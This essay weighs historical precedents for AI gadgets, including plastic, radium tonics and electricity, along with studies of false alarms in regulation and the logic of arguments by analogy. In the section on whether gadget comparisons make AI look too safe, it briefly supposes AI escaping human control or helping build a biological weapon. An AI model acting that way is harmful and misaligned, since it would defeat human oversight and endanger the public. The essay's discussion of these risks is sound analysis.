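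Orben's cases are also nearly all media, and the worry is nearly always about the young, so they are a close match for talking toys and a poor one for a device that records meetings. Even talking toys differ from radio, which could not answer a child. Orben advises researchers to study the feature that sets a technology apart, which here would be the ability to answer. Public alarm is also a poor guide to danger, and can be too high or too low. Radio caused a great deal of worry, while the buyers of radium tonics were enthusiastic.

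### AI as normal technology

People often cite the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as a reason for calm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they reject both utopian and dystopian pictures of AI as something like a separate species. They group it with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were still "normal" in their sense.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the delay between inventing a technology and feeling its effects. Researchers first develop a capability, then companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each step can happen only so fast. An account published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, uses factories as an example. Early factory owners gained little from electricity when they replaced the steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came after they gave each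 machine its own small motor and rearranged the building. Because harm, like benefit, comes from use, Narayanan and Kapoor think people will have many chances to intervene. The rapid progress in AI models in 2026 does not by itself refute them, since they expect slow effects even when capabilities improve fast.

This may not be reassuring about gadgets, because plastic was a normal technology too. It spread over decades, which gave shops and food companies time to adapt, but they adapted by building their business around disposable packaging, which is a large part of the problem. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from a critic, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from "impacts arrive gradually" to the conclusion that AI resembles earlier technologies. Even a close resemblance would not make AI safe, which is more relevant to this dispute. Gadgets also skip the slowest step,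 which is reorganising an institution around AI. That may take a hospital years, but a child can use a talking toy the same morning they unwrap it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a normal technology can cause harm. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they write that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers, as did "AI psychosis", the name for delusions that seem to develop or worsen in long conversations with a chatbot. They add that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. If forecasters miss real harms and predict others that do not occur, a list of expected dangers is a weak basis for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend resilience, the ability to respond quickly to unforeseen harms, which is close to the corrigibility Collingridge recommended.

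### How often warnings turn out to be wrong

The claim that most alarms are false can be tested partly by counting them, and researchers have tried. The best-known attempt began with *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Hansen and Tickner returned to it in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume *Late lessons from early warnings*. Most of that volume describes warnings that governments ignored, but this chapter looks for cases where governments acted on false alarms.

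They searched books, articles and websites, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. Many of the cases came from a few authors who were critical of environmental rules. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm, or "regulatory false positive", only if a government had acted against a suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence" (a probability of 67 to 95 per cent) that the risk did not exist. They checked each case against international scientific reviews where these existed, then national reviews, and finally journal articles.

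Only four of the 88 passed. The cases in Hansen and Tickner's list divide as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Reason for the verdict | Example |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Both the hazard and people's or nature's exposure to it exist | Acid rain |
| Undecided | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Never regulated | 11 | People raised an alarm but no government acted on it | The MMR vaccine and autism |
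| Too narrow a view of the risk | 7 | The critics overlooked another danger from the same source | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off | 6 | Action against one risk could create another | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | The government acted and the risk was not real | Saccharin |

In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that it did so through a process that does not apply to humans. American regulators also held back food irradiation, which kills bacteria, for longer than the evidence on consumers' health justified. Two other false alarms were bad forecasts. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return in full force, and in 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu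 epidemic that never came. Only saccharin and irradiated food have much in common with an AI gadget, since both were products that people worried about buying.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their numbers do not quite support this. Their 88 cases are a collection of complaints about regulation, and nobody knows how many warnings they came from, so the four false alarms among them do not give the rate at which warnings prove false. The 32 undecided cases cannot be counted as true warnings either. If all of them proved false, the total would rise from four to 36, or 41 per cent. At least one now looks more like a false alarm, because a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found in 2024 that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

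The definition also keeps the number of false alarms low. The MMR scare is not on the list because no government withdrew the vaccine, although the claim was false and vaccination rates in Britain fell. In the ordinary sense, it was one of the most damaging false alarms of recent decades. It is instead in a category with the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many thousands of women, so that category mixes false warnings with true ones. Proof of safety is also hard to obtain. Hansen and Tickner themselves note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for substances that probably do not cause cancer.

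Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to the original study on different grounds. He argued that Hansen and his colleagues had labelled many uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He said they had sometimes treated a statistical association as proof of causation, or deliberately cautious official assumptions as true values, and that such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they stand by the main result.

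The sociologist Allan Mazur used a better sample. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book of the same name, he examined 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971. An earlier researcher had compiled the list, and nobody had selected the cases for being false. With a generation of hindsight, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. The share of false alarms was therefore 42 per cent, although a sample of 31 allows a wide margin of error. That share is high enough to justify caution about believing a warning, but it does not support the claim that most warnings are false. The counts also don't cover exaggeration, which can occur even when a risk is real.

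Mazur also found that valid and mistaken warnings tended to differ from the start. Valid warnings more often came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, and mistaken ones from government officials or campaign groups. Warnings were also more likely to be valid if they appeared when the news was not already full of other health scares. The amount of hype made no difference. By these signs, the warnings about AI gadgets look less likely to be valid, because many come from essayists and campaigners at a time when alarming news about AI is everywhere. But Rachel Carson's warning about pesticides in *Silent Spring* had the same weaknesses. Parents would learn far more from a careful study of children who had lived with a talking toy for two years than from the origins of the warning.

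### When a warning works

Counts of false alarms can also include warnings that worked. If people act on a warning and prevent the harm, the warning can look mistaken afterwards.

Nitrites in bacon are an example. Meat companies use these salts to preserve colour and to stop the growth of the bacteria that cause botulism, an often fatal kind of food poisoning. In the 1970s American scientists found that nitrites can form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. Regulators decided against a ban because of the risk of botulism. Instead, in 1978, the Department of Agriculture required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which hinders nitrosamines from forming. Within a year of starting to test bacon, the department found nearly all of it free of measurable nitrosamines. Nitrite levels in cured meat eventually fell by about four-fifths.

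Two critics of regulation, Lieberman and Kwon, later listed nitrites among the great unfounded health scares. Hansen and Tickner think the episode looks more like a risk that was managed well. The concern had some basis, since the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified processed meat as a cause of cancer in 2015.

The same reasoning can protect a bad warning, because anyone whose prediction fails can say that the precautions worked. One way to check is to look at places that took no precautions. The American government vaccinated about 40 million people against swine flu in 1976, a fifth of the population, but the disease did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, so the American vaccinations cannot have been the reason. The vaccine also appeared to cause some cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and a few were fatal. A similar comparison may become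 possible for AI gadgets if some countries restrict them and others do not.

### Harm during the transition

Even if AI follows the course of earlier technologies, the people who live through the change may not benefit. David Manheim (2026), in *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, accepts that technology has made life better in the long run but argues that the largest changes harmed most of the people they first affected. Farming produced more food, but by his account it also brought some ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives. Industry brought cheap goods, but also dangerous factories, crowded towns and higher death rates for about a century, by his estimate.

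Some of Manheim's evidence is weak. He writes that over a third of the British population worked in a factory in 1840. A figure that size fits the share of workers in all manufacturing, most of whom worked in small workshops or at home. To look beyond farming and industry, he asked ChatGPT to name the five largest technological transformations and say whether each had plausibly harmed most people at first. He admits that the question was leading and that a more neutral version had turned up no harms. One reader objected that electricity and telecommunications had spread smoothly and helped people almost at once. Manheim agreed that electrification was arguable, so his argument does not refute Manjengwa's precedent.

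Manheim also names exceptions, including vaccines, sanitation, refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles. He thinks these differ because they benefited people directly, whereas technologies that change production or how people organise themselves tend to benefit the powerful first, often at the expense of others. He therefore expects AI to have a bad period even if it turns out well. He gives two-to-one odds that, if superintelligent AI has brought a reasonably good future by 2040, people will widely agree there was a time when AI clearly did more harm than good.

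Unlike the slow damage from radium or microplastics, the harms he has in mind, such as mass unemployment and war, would be obvious to everyone as they happened. Most of them also have little to do with gadgets. A pendant that reminds its owner of appointments has more in common with a bicycle than with a cotton mill. The model behind it is closer to the mill, because companies can also use it to replace workers.

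## The case that historical analogies prove little by themselves

The teams in Paris agreed on most of the history, including that plastic polluted the oceans and that electricity became much safer. They disagreed about which of the two AI resembles, and neither history can settle that. Sceptics about analogy ask each side to name a cause at work in both AI and the precedent it cites. Until somebody does, they think neither precedent justifies alarm or calm about AI.

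### How an argument by analogy works

The philosopher Paul Bartha sets out the standard form of an argument by analogy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). If one thing (the source) is like another (the target) in some known respects, and the source has a further feature, then the target probably has it too. In 1785, for example, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid suggested that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

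Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, analysed such arguments in 1966 using three terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the known similarities, and the negative analogy is the known differences. The neutral analogy is the features of the source that the target may or may not share. Predictions, such as Reid's prediction of life, come from the neutral analogy.

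Hesse set out analogies in two columns, one for features of the source and one for features of the target. Similarities run across the columns; for example, the Earth and Mars both have moons. Causal relations run down them, so Reid's argument also depends on whether having a moon has anything to do with supporting life. His list of similarities is accurate, but he did not show that these features make a planet habitable.

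Adding more similarities does not solve this. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that the relation "the same colour as" between swans has the same logical properties as "the same length as" between lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length do too.

Hesse therefore required a causal link, in the source, between the known similarities and the predicted feature. She also ruled out any analogy whose target was known to lack an essential part of the cause. Bartha thinks requiring a causal link is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Metal points attracted electricity, so he predicted that they would attract lightning. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this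 attraction, but his guess was reasonable, and experiments in 1752 confirmed it.

Bartha's own test has two conditions. First, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the predicted feature in the source, whether by causation, strong correlation or, in mathematics, proof. Second, there must be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would break it.

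### The missing premise in the plastic argument

The shortest version of the plastic argument goes like this:

1. Plastic was everywhere.
2. Plastic did harm.
3. AI is everywhere.
4. Therefore AI will do harm.

The argument fails Bartha's first condition because nothing in its first two lines connects being everywhere with doing harm. Soap is also everywhere, and it prevents disease, so an argument of the same form could conclude that AI will prevent disease.

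Wide use multiplies whatever effect a product has. If each of N objects does harm h, the total harm is N × h, which is zero when h is zero, however large N is. The spread of AI is therefore a good reason to care about any harm AI does, but it is not evidence that AI does harm.

The damage from plastic depended instead on the pieces lasting. Suppose r tonnes of a pollutant enter the sea each year, and a fraction k of what is there disappears each year. The amount grows until losses match arrivals, at r/k tonnes. If half disappears every year, the total levels off at two years' worth of pollution. If only a thousandth disappears, it levels off at a thousand years' worth, so in practice it keeps growing. Plastic is close to the second case.

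One way to repair the argument is to add the premise that plastic did harm because each object left behind something damaging that lasted, and that each use of AI does the same. The conclusion then follows, at least if people go on using AI. But it now depends almost entirely on the new premise, and half of that premise is a claim about AI, which only evidence about AI can support, and with that evidence there would be little need for the comparison to plastic.

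Hesse's three terms show where the evidence is missing:

| | Plastic | AI gadgets |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Companies put it into ordinary goods before anyone knew its long-term effects | Companies are doing the same |
| Negative analogy | Nobody can alter a plastic object from a distance after the sale | The company can change the model at any time |
| Neutral analogy | Small effects lasted and added up | Nobody knows whether they do |

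The difference in the second row weakens the comparison but does not defeat it. A company can change how a talking toy speaks to a child tomorrow, but it cannot undo any effect that a year of conversations has already had. Researchers could find out whether such effects last by testing children's patience with other children before they get the toy, after three months with it, and again after three months without it. They could then compare the results with those of children who never had one. If the effect had gone by the last test, the toy would differ from plastic in the respect that matters most, which is how long its effects last.

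Another mechanism, which is easier to establish, is that sellers have little reason to look for a harm that buyers cannot detect. This was true of plastic and is probably true of AI gadgets. It supports the conclusion that the market will be late to correct any slow harm the gadgets cause, but it is not evidence that they cause harm.

The electricity argument also has a gap. Faulty wiring did damage that people could trace and insurers had to pay for. Optimists about AI gadgets would have to show that people will notice and trace the harm these gadgets do, and that someone will have to pay for it.

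### How leaders have used precedents

Analogy is perhaps the most common way policymakers use history, and according to History & Policy (2016), many historians are deeply suspicious of it. The American historian Ernest May wrote in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) that makers of foreign policy "ordinarily use history badly", in a passage quoted in RealClearWorld's *What If We Are Wrong?* (2021). They tend to seize on the first analogy that comes to mind, according to a summary of his argument by Farnam Street, a website about decision-making. For instance, the isolationism the United States practised in the 1930s might have kept it out of the First World War, but did not keep it out of the Second.

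Radium and plastic come to mind easily because their stories are vivid. Few people would think of the pocket calculator, which alarmed many teachers in the 1970s but seems to have done little damage.

May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt taught a course for senior officials at Harvard, and they proposed a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). According to The New York Review of Books, officials should first sort what they believe about the present situation into what is known, what is unclear and what they presume. Then they should list the similarities and differences between the present and the supposed precedent.

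The 1979 dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba shows the value of sorting most clearly, because nobody did it. When American intelligence confirmed that the brigade was there, politicians presumed that it had just arrived and demanded that it leave. Nobody had asked how long it had been there, which was almost certainly since 1962. While the government was finding this out, an arms treaty that it badly wanted lost support in the Senate.

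Harry Truman's decisions in Korea show why it helps to list the differences between two cases as well as the likenesses. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, Truman thought of Hitler and Mussolini, whom the democracies had failed to stop in the 1930s. Neustadt and May support his decision to send troops. But the lesson of the 1930s was at most that an invasion should be repelled. Truman went on to invade the North, China entered the war, and its forces drove the Americans back. Listing likenesses and differences might have shown him that his precedent supported only the defence of the South. Similarly, radium tonics may justify making companies prove their health claims without justifying a ban on AI pendants.

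Lists of similarities and differences can also mislead. In 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memo comparing America's position in Vietnam with France's in 1954. He found many differences and almost no similarities. The French had been defending a colony with half a million troops, in a war unpopular at home, while the American commitment was small and Johnson had just won a landslide election. All this was broadly true, but Bundy had chosen the year France lost. France in 1950 would have been a closer match, and by 1968 the United States also had half a million troops in an unpopular war.

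The comparison with plastic depends just as much on the date chosen. AI pendants look very different from plastic in 2026, because plastic is entrenched and they are not. They look much more like plastic in 1950, before most disposable packaging existed.

*Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) draws on declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to argue that the officials who took the United States into Vietnam reasoned from precedents, rather than deciding first and looking for precedents afterwards. Three precedents can account for the choices of 1965: Korea, the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu, and Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938. Johnson wrote in a private note, "To give in = another Munich."

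The Munich analogy was attractive because leaders could use it to answer many questions at once. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) explains that leaders use such an analogy to judge how much is at stake, what is right, what to do and how likely it is to succeed. The analogy also rests on the untestable assumption that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler. Supporters of the plastic precedent similarly assume that early restrictions would have prevented most of the pollution. That is plausible, but no large country tried such restrictions.

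Khong concludes that analogies have generally led policymakers astray, because stressing similarities hides crucial differences. His cases do not quite prove this, because Johnson's critics also argued from history, and they were right. George Ball, a senior diplomat, took Korea as a warning against long, limited wars. Vice-President Hubert Humphrey reminded Johnson that their party had lost the White House because of Korea. Johnson erred in 1965 by preferring the worse precedents to the better ones. Scholars also tend to study wars that went badly, which makes analogies look worse than they are. The historian William Inboden agrees that policymakers often misuse history, but thinks they use it in more varied ways than their critics recognise.

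### Comparisons for AI and their effects on policy

Plastic and electricity are two of many things AI has been compared to. *AI is Like…* (2023), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 comparisons from experts, policymakers and public debate. It sorts them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or what side effects it has. They include comparisons to a brain, an alien, a slave, a weapon, a judge and a pollutant.

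Maas argues that each comparison makes some policies look natural and others irrelevant. People who think of AI as an environmental pollutant will look at the energy that companies use to train models. Those who call it the new electricity will ask how the whole economy can use it and who will gain. For those who see it as a product, product-safety law is the obvious answer.

The choice of analogy can have large consequences in court. The American law Section 230 protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker may share some of that protection if judges decide that the chatbot is like a search engine, but may be liable for its output if they decide that it creates its own content. The same choice could determine whether parents can sue over something a talking toy told their child.

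It is harder to show that comparisons change what governments do. Maas notes that the American military treated the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of war like land or sea, and that this supported the creation of a new command. But the United States would have had to defend its networks whatever it called them. He also cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime in a city. Those who read that crime was a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher policing than those who read that it was a "virus", though most people in both groups recommended it. Gerard Steen and colleagues ran follow-up experiments in 2014 and found no such effect.

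Research on the subject is growing but uneven. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, complains that scholars define their terms so differently that their results are hard to compare, and offers a common list of 49 types based on 685 metaphors and 82 earlier studies. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent work, finds surprisingly little on pollution metaphors, although people use them very often. It is therefore unknown whether calling AI "the new plastic" changes anybody's opinion about regulation.

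In *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, Miranda Bogen thinks that anyone who offers an analogy for AI is also arguing about who should be in charge of it. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons mostly want arms control and a small group of experts with security clearance. Those who compare it to electricity want investment and few obstacles to innovation, and those who compare it to social media want content rules and accountable companies. Her own comparison with industrial chemicals would give a large role to the scientists who measure exposure and risk.

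This is a good reason to ask what a speaker wants, but it does not make the comparison wrong. A chemical company had obvious motives for calling its products safe, but only tests could show whether they were.

### Lessons from the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the most thorough review of a single analogy for AI. Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history. She kept 43, all of which engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations. She sorted them into four areas: the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

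AI differs considerably from nuclear weapons. Software is easy to copy and hard to detect, unlike the warheads and uranium that inspectors can count and weigh. Private companies lead in AI, but governments built the first nuclear weapons. People also disagree about what AI can do, while nobody doubted what the bomb could do after Hiroshima.

Hatz's main finding is that researchers get some use from the comparison despite these differences. They borrow concepts, such as deterrence, and adapt them. They recover bold, forgotten ideas, including proposals in the 1940s to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. They also study failures such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for an international body to control atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Some researchers conclude that rivals will also reject any AI treaty that locks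 in one country's advantage.

An analogy can be informative even where it doesn't fit. Many people have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Researchers worked out why software would be harder to inspect, and this led them to focus on advanced computer chips, which are physical objects that come from a few suppliers.

These uses of analogy produce ideas but do not show that the ideas are correct. Hatz selected works that already treated the nuclear case as worth learning from, so it is no surprise that they contain lessons from it. The works include the caveat that nuclear weapons are one case, and that nobody can rerun the 1940s to see whether another policy would have done better. The same caution applies to radium and plastic, which are only two precedents.

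### Whether gadget comparisons make AI look too safe

The nuclear comparison also raises an objection to the whole debate about gadgets. If AI could help someone build a biological weapon, or could escape human control, comparing it to tonics and carrier bags makes the danger look far too small, because the worst most people imagine from a consumer product is some sick customers and a recall.

Maas's work supports a version of this worry. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* reports his warning that treating AI as a product may divert attention from risks that arise while companies are still developing it. Product-safety law mostly applies to goods that reach the market, but a dangerous model could do serious damage inside the company that made it before it was built into a consumer gadget.

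One response is to use several comparisons at once. Makrehchi's *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology for its extreme risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and with earlier computing for its spread among ordinary users. He expects institutions to cope with the usual effects of AI, as they eventually did with those of earlier technologies, but he thinks the extreme risks may be different. The past is a weak guide to extreme risks in any case, because people can only record disasters that somebody survived.

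The objection is right about AI models but mostly irrelevant to gadgets. Deciding whether a toy is good for a child does not require settling whether AI threatens humanity. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that AI as a whole is safe because the toy was harmless.

### A reason to look for harm

Supporters of the historical comparisons can reasonably reply to sceptics that an analogy does not need to predict a harm to justify looking for one. Bartha, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes between calling an idea plausible because it is probable to some degree and calling it plausible only because there are enough grounds to investigate it.

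In 1934, the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann was testing new compounds as treatments for muscle spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which scientists had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also kill pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that it did. The resemblance to morphine was a reason to run those tests, whose results then gave doctors a reason to use the drug. Franklin likewise listed the similarities between lightning and electricity and then wrote, "Let the experiment be made."

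By this standard, the history of plastic is a reasonable basis for studying whether the effects of AI gadgets add up over years. Radium dial painters had far more contact with the paint than the people who wore the watches, so a different study might begin with the heaviest users of AI gadgets.

An analogy can also lead researchers to look for the wrong thing. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought that atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched the spectrum for the patterns a vibrating object would produce. Quantum theory later provided the true explanation, which was entirely different. Similarly, researchers who look only for slow harms from AI gadgets, like those from plastics, could miss harms that are fast or affect only a few people.

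A historical analogy may justify an investigation without justifying a ban. A study of talking toys costs little and does no damage if the toys prove harmless, so a loose resemblance to past cases may be enough to justify it. A ban deprives people of a product they may like or need, so it requires better evidence. Rules requiring companies to keep records and share them with researchers fall somewhere in between.

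### Six questions for any precedent

People who cite a precedent usually describe its outcome, but they need to know what caused that outcome to tell whether the same mechanism is at work in another case. Six questions cover most of this. Neustadt and May's advice to separate what is known from what is unclear and what is presumed applies to each answer.

1. *Did the product work?* If it did, it had benefits to set against its harms, and people were probably slower to give it up.
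2. *Who knew of the harm?* If nobody knew, the remedy is research. If the company knew and kept quiet, a duty to publish may work faster.
3. *How long was the delay?* This means the time from exposure to injury, and also the time from the first good evidence to action. A government can shorten only the second.
4. *How was the harm measured?* Researchers usually compare people who were exposed with people who were not. When nearly everyone has been exposed, they need another method, and a failure to find harm may mean very little.
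5. *Could the product be withdrawn?* The answer depends largely on how entrenched it had become by the time the harm was clear.
6. *What remained afterwards?* Sales can stop while the harm continues, because of what is still in the ground, in people's bodies or in their habits.

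## What was known about radium while it was being sold

The companies that sold radium knew much more about its dangers than their buyers, who were largely unaware of them until the women who painted watch dials began to die. Many people remember the radium craze as an innocent mistake by both groups. By 1914 the largest American producer was giving its laboratory staff forceps because radium had burned their fingers. William Bailey sold most of his radium water, Radithor, after newspapers had reported a "new radium disease" among the dial painters.

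Scientists knew almost from the start that radium outside the body can burn the skin. They took much longer to learn that radium inside the body settles in the bones and can kill years later. A few people suspected this in 1923, and the main experts agreed on it by 1928.

### An industry in search of customers

In Europe, governments and public institutes controlled much of the radium and reserved it for hospitals and laboratories. Austria bought the mines at St. Joachimsthal in Bohemia and stopped exporting their ore in 1912. In the United States, radium was privately owned. Maria Rentetzi's *The Radium Industry in the United States* (2022) presents Joseph Flannery as the industry's leading figure. Flannery was a Pittsburgh businessman who had gone to Europe to find radium to treat his sister's cancer and learned how scarce it was. He founded the Standard Chemical Company in 1911. To make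 one gram of radium, the company needed 500 tons of ore from remote parts of Colorado and Utah, 500 tons of chemicals and 1,000 tons of coal. Flannery paid for this before there was a market for radium, so he had to create one.

He wanted the public to think of radium as medicine, not magic. Standard Chemical ran a biological laboratory, and from 1913 to 1921 it supported a journal, *Radium*, in which physicians described the diseases they had treated. A 1915 advertisement in the journal cited the American Medical Association's approval. Rentetzi argues that the company's commercial interests determined how it presented the science. Rowland, in *Radium in Humans* (1994), a history of the American research, thinks the experiments look like serious medicine. Both may be right, since the researchers did real experiments while their employer sold the drug.

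In 1914 Congress considered a bill for a more European arrangement. Franklin Lane, the secretary of the interior, wanted the government to take control of public land that contained radium ore. Robert Abbe, a New York surgeon who supported the bill, predicted that if companies could sell radium freely, doctors all over the country would buy a little "as a toy" without knowing how to use it. Flannery went to Washington to oppose the bill, and it failed. By the 1920s about 80 per cent of the world's radium came from the United States.

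Abbe turned out to be right about the doctors. But the bill's supporters mainly wanted affordable radium for cancer patients, and safety was a minor concern. Public control also didn't keep Europeans away from radium cures. St. Joachimsthal itself became a radium spa, and in the 1930s French shops sold a face cream, Tho-Radia, that contained radium and thorium. Public ownership would probably have made radium tonics rarer in America, but it would not have shown anyone that they were dangerous.

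### Mild radium therapy

Doctors used radium in two ways. To treat cancer, they usually placed a strong source against the tumour for some hours and then removed it. In "mild radium therapy", they gave the patient a much smaller amount by drink or injection and did not remove it.

The idea of drinking radium came from hot springs, according to *Hot springs, radium water and radioactive quack cures*, a page from the radiation museum of Oak Ridge Associated Universities (ORAU). Invalids had visited them for centuries. When physicists found early in the twentieth century that many of the waters were radioactive, it was reasonable to guess that the radioactivity was what helped. Pierre Curie was among those who investigated the waters (Dutreix, Tubiana and Pierquin, 1998, *The hazy dawn of brachytherapy*).

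The springs mostly contained radon, a gas that radium gives off as it decays. Half of any quantity of radon decays in about four days, and a person who drinks it breathes most of it out within hours. Dissolved radium is far more dangerous because some of it stays in the body for life. Sellers called both "radium water", so experience with one seemed to support using the other.

Believers in mild therapy thought that small doses of radiation stimulate cells, although large doses kill them. They had some experimental support. In 1921 Sidney Russ and colleagues in London reported that tumours grew more slowly in rats that had received brief daily X-rays beforehand. The United States Radium Corporation included a summary of this work in *Abstracts of Selected Articles on Radium and Radium Therapy* (1922), a book it produced for doctors. But X-rays stop when the operator switches off the tube,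 so the experiment was a poor guide to the effects of a substance that would irradiate a patient for decades.

Evidence from patients was weaker still. Frederick Proescher, who directed Standard Chemical's research laboratory, reported in 1913 and 1914 that he had injected 34 people with radium. He thought patients tolerated doses of up to 1,000 microcuries well (a microcurie is the activity of about a millionth of a gram of radium) and put the fatal dose at 60,000. Rowland later estimated that a woman injected with 1,000 microcuries has a 30 to 50 per cent chance of developing cancer of the bone or head, 5 to 50 years afterwards or even later. Proescher could not have seen these cancers, because the company produced its first radium only at the end of 1912 and he could have followed his patients for two years at most.

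C. Everett Field, a New York physician, said in 1921 that he had given over 7,000 radium injections since 1913 and had seen a marked rise in red blood cells every time but once. He did not compare these patients with untreated ones. He had also briefly managed a sales office for Standard Chemical's marketing company. In 1926 he said he had given 6,000 treatments in the previous 12 years, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure. Francis Carter Wood, who directed a cancer research institute in New York, reportedly said that "if anything it kills the red blood-cells". Doctors were therefore already publicly disagreeing about the treatment four years before Bailey began selling Radithor.

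Most of those who prescribed radium seem to have believed in it. Field's body contained radium when he died at 81. Findley John, a doctor in the Midwest who treated hundreds of people, also gave it to his wife and took a large amount himself. John was alive at 82, but researchers later traced 29 of his patients and found that six had developed cancers of the kinds that radium causes. The sample is biased because some patients came to the researchers' attention through their symptoms. Even so, the case shows how badly a doctor's own good health could mislead him.

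### What radium does in bone

Radium and calcium belong to the same chemical family and form ions with the same charge, so a radium ion can replace a calcium ion in bone mineral. The gut absorbs only about a fifth of the radium a person swallows, and the body excretes most of that fairly quickly.

Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago worked out the rate from patients at a state mental hospital in Elgin, Illinois. Doctors there had injected 32 people with known amounts of radium around 1930, mostly as a treatment for schizophrenia. If t is the number of days since the injection, the fraction R still in the body is

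R = 0.54 × t^(−0.52)

The body retains 54 per cent of the radium after one day, about 2.5 per cent after a year, and about 0.8 per cent after ten years. The loss keeps slowing, so a little remains for life.

Alpha particles travel less than a tenth of a millimetre in tissue, so nearly all their energy goes into the cells next to this remaining radium. When bone cells die, the jaw may decay or a thigh bone may break without a fall. Damage to the marrow, which makes blood, can cause fatal anaemia. Other cells survive with damaged DNA and may become cancerous decades later. The radium in the bones also keeps producing radon, some of which the person breathes out, so doctors could detect radium in a living patient by testing the breath.

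### Warnings before the dial painters fell ill

Henri Becquerel, the discoverer of radioactivity, burned himself in 1901 by carrying a tube of radium in his waistcoat pocket. The burn gave Pierre Curie the idea that radium might be useful in medicine. A few years later the *Hygienic Gazette*, in an article reproduced by Today in Science History, called the list of disasters from radium and X-rays "simply appalling". But the victims it named had worked mainly with X-rays, so readers could easily have concluded that radium was safer.

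At Standard Chemical, all five employees who regularly handled tubes of radium had extensive burns on their thumbs and fingers. According to Rentetzi, the company introduced forceps in 1914 but waited about seven more years to put up lead shields to protect the torso.

U.S. Radium, the company that employed the New Jersey dial painters, included a section on dangers in its 1922 book for doctors. *Radium girls* (Kovarik and Neuzil, 1996) describes such a section in one of the company's publications as having dozens of references, some dating from 1906. The 1922 book has only five, the oldest from 1916. One of the doctors cited reported nine people with injured fingers. Another described severe anaemia in a nurse, an attendant and a laboratory boy, and warned that radium can damage the blood without causing pain. A third recommended that people who prepared radium sit behind two centimetres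 of lead.

All five were about radiation from outside the body. But the section on apparatus included an ear specialist's warning, which he had published in 1917, that radon left in the middle ear could do harm later because one of its decay products lasts for many years. The painters faced a similar danger, from a radioactive substance that could settle in the body and go on doing damage, but nobody seems to have applied the warning to them. The book also reported Field's thousands of injections as a success.

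### The dial painters

The painters used a mixture of zinc sulphide, glue, water and a tiny amount of radium. From about 1919 the company also used mesothorium, a cheaper form of radium with a half-life of less than six years. Fine numerals needed a sharp brush, so instructors told the women to shape the tip with their lips. Grace Fryer, who started in 1917, did this about six times for each dial. The company paid by the dial, and the fastest workers swallowed the most paint. The statistician Frederick Hoffman later calculated that a fast worker who licked her brush 14 times per dial and painted 250 dials a day would swallow 1.75 grams of paint daily.

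Chemists in the same factory typically worked with lead screens, masks and tongs, according to Kovarik and Neuzil, while the painters had no protection. This is good evidence that the company treated the two groups differently, but weak evidence that it knew licking brushes was dangerous, because the chemists handled strong sources and the screens were there to protect them from rays and burns. Some chemists were careless too. One who had serious lesions on his hands scoffed at a visiting scientist's warning and died within about a year.

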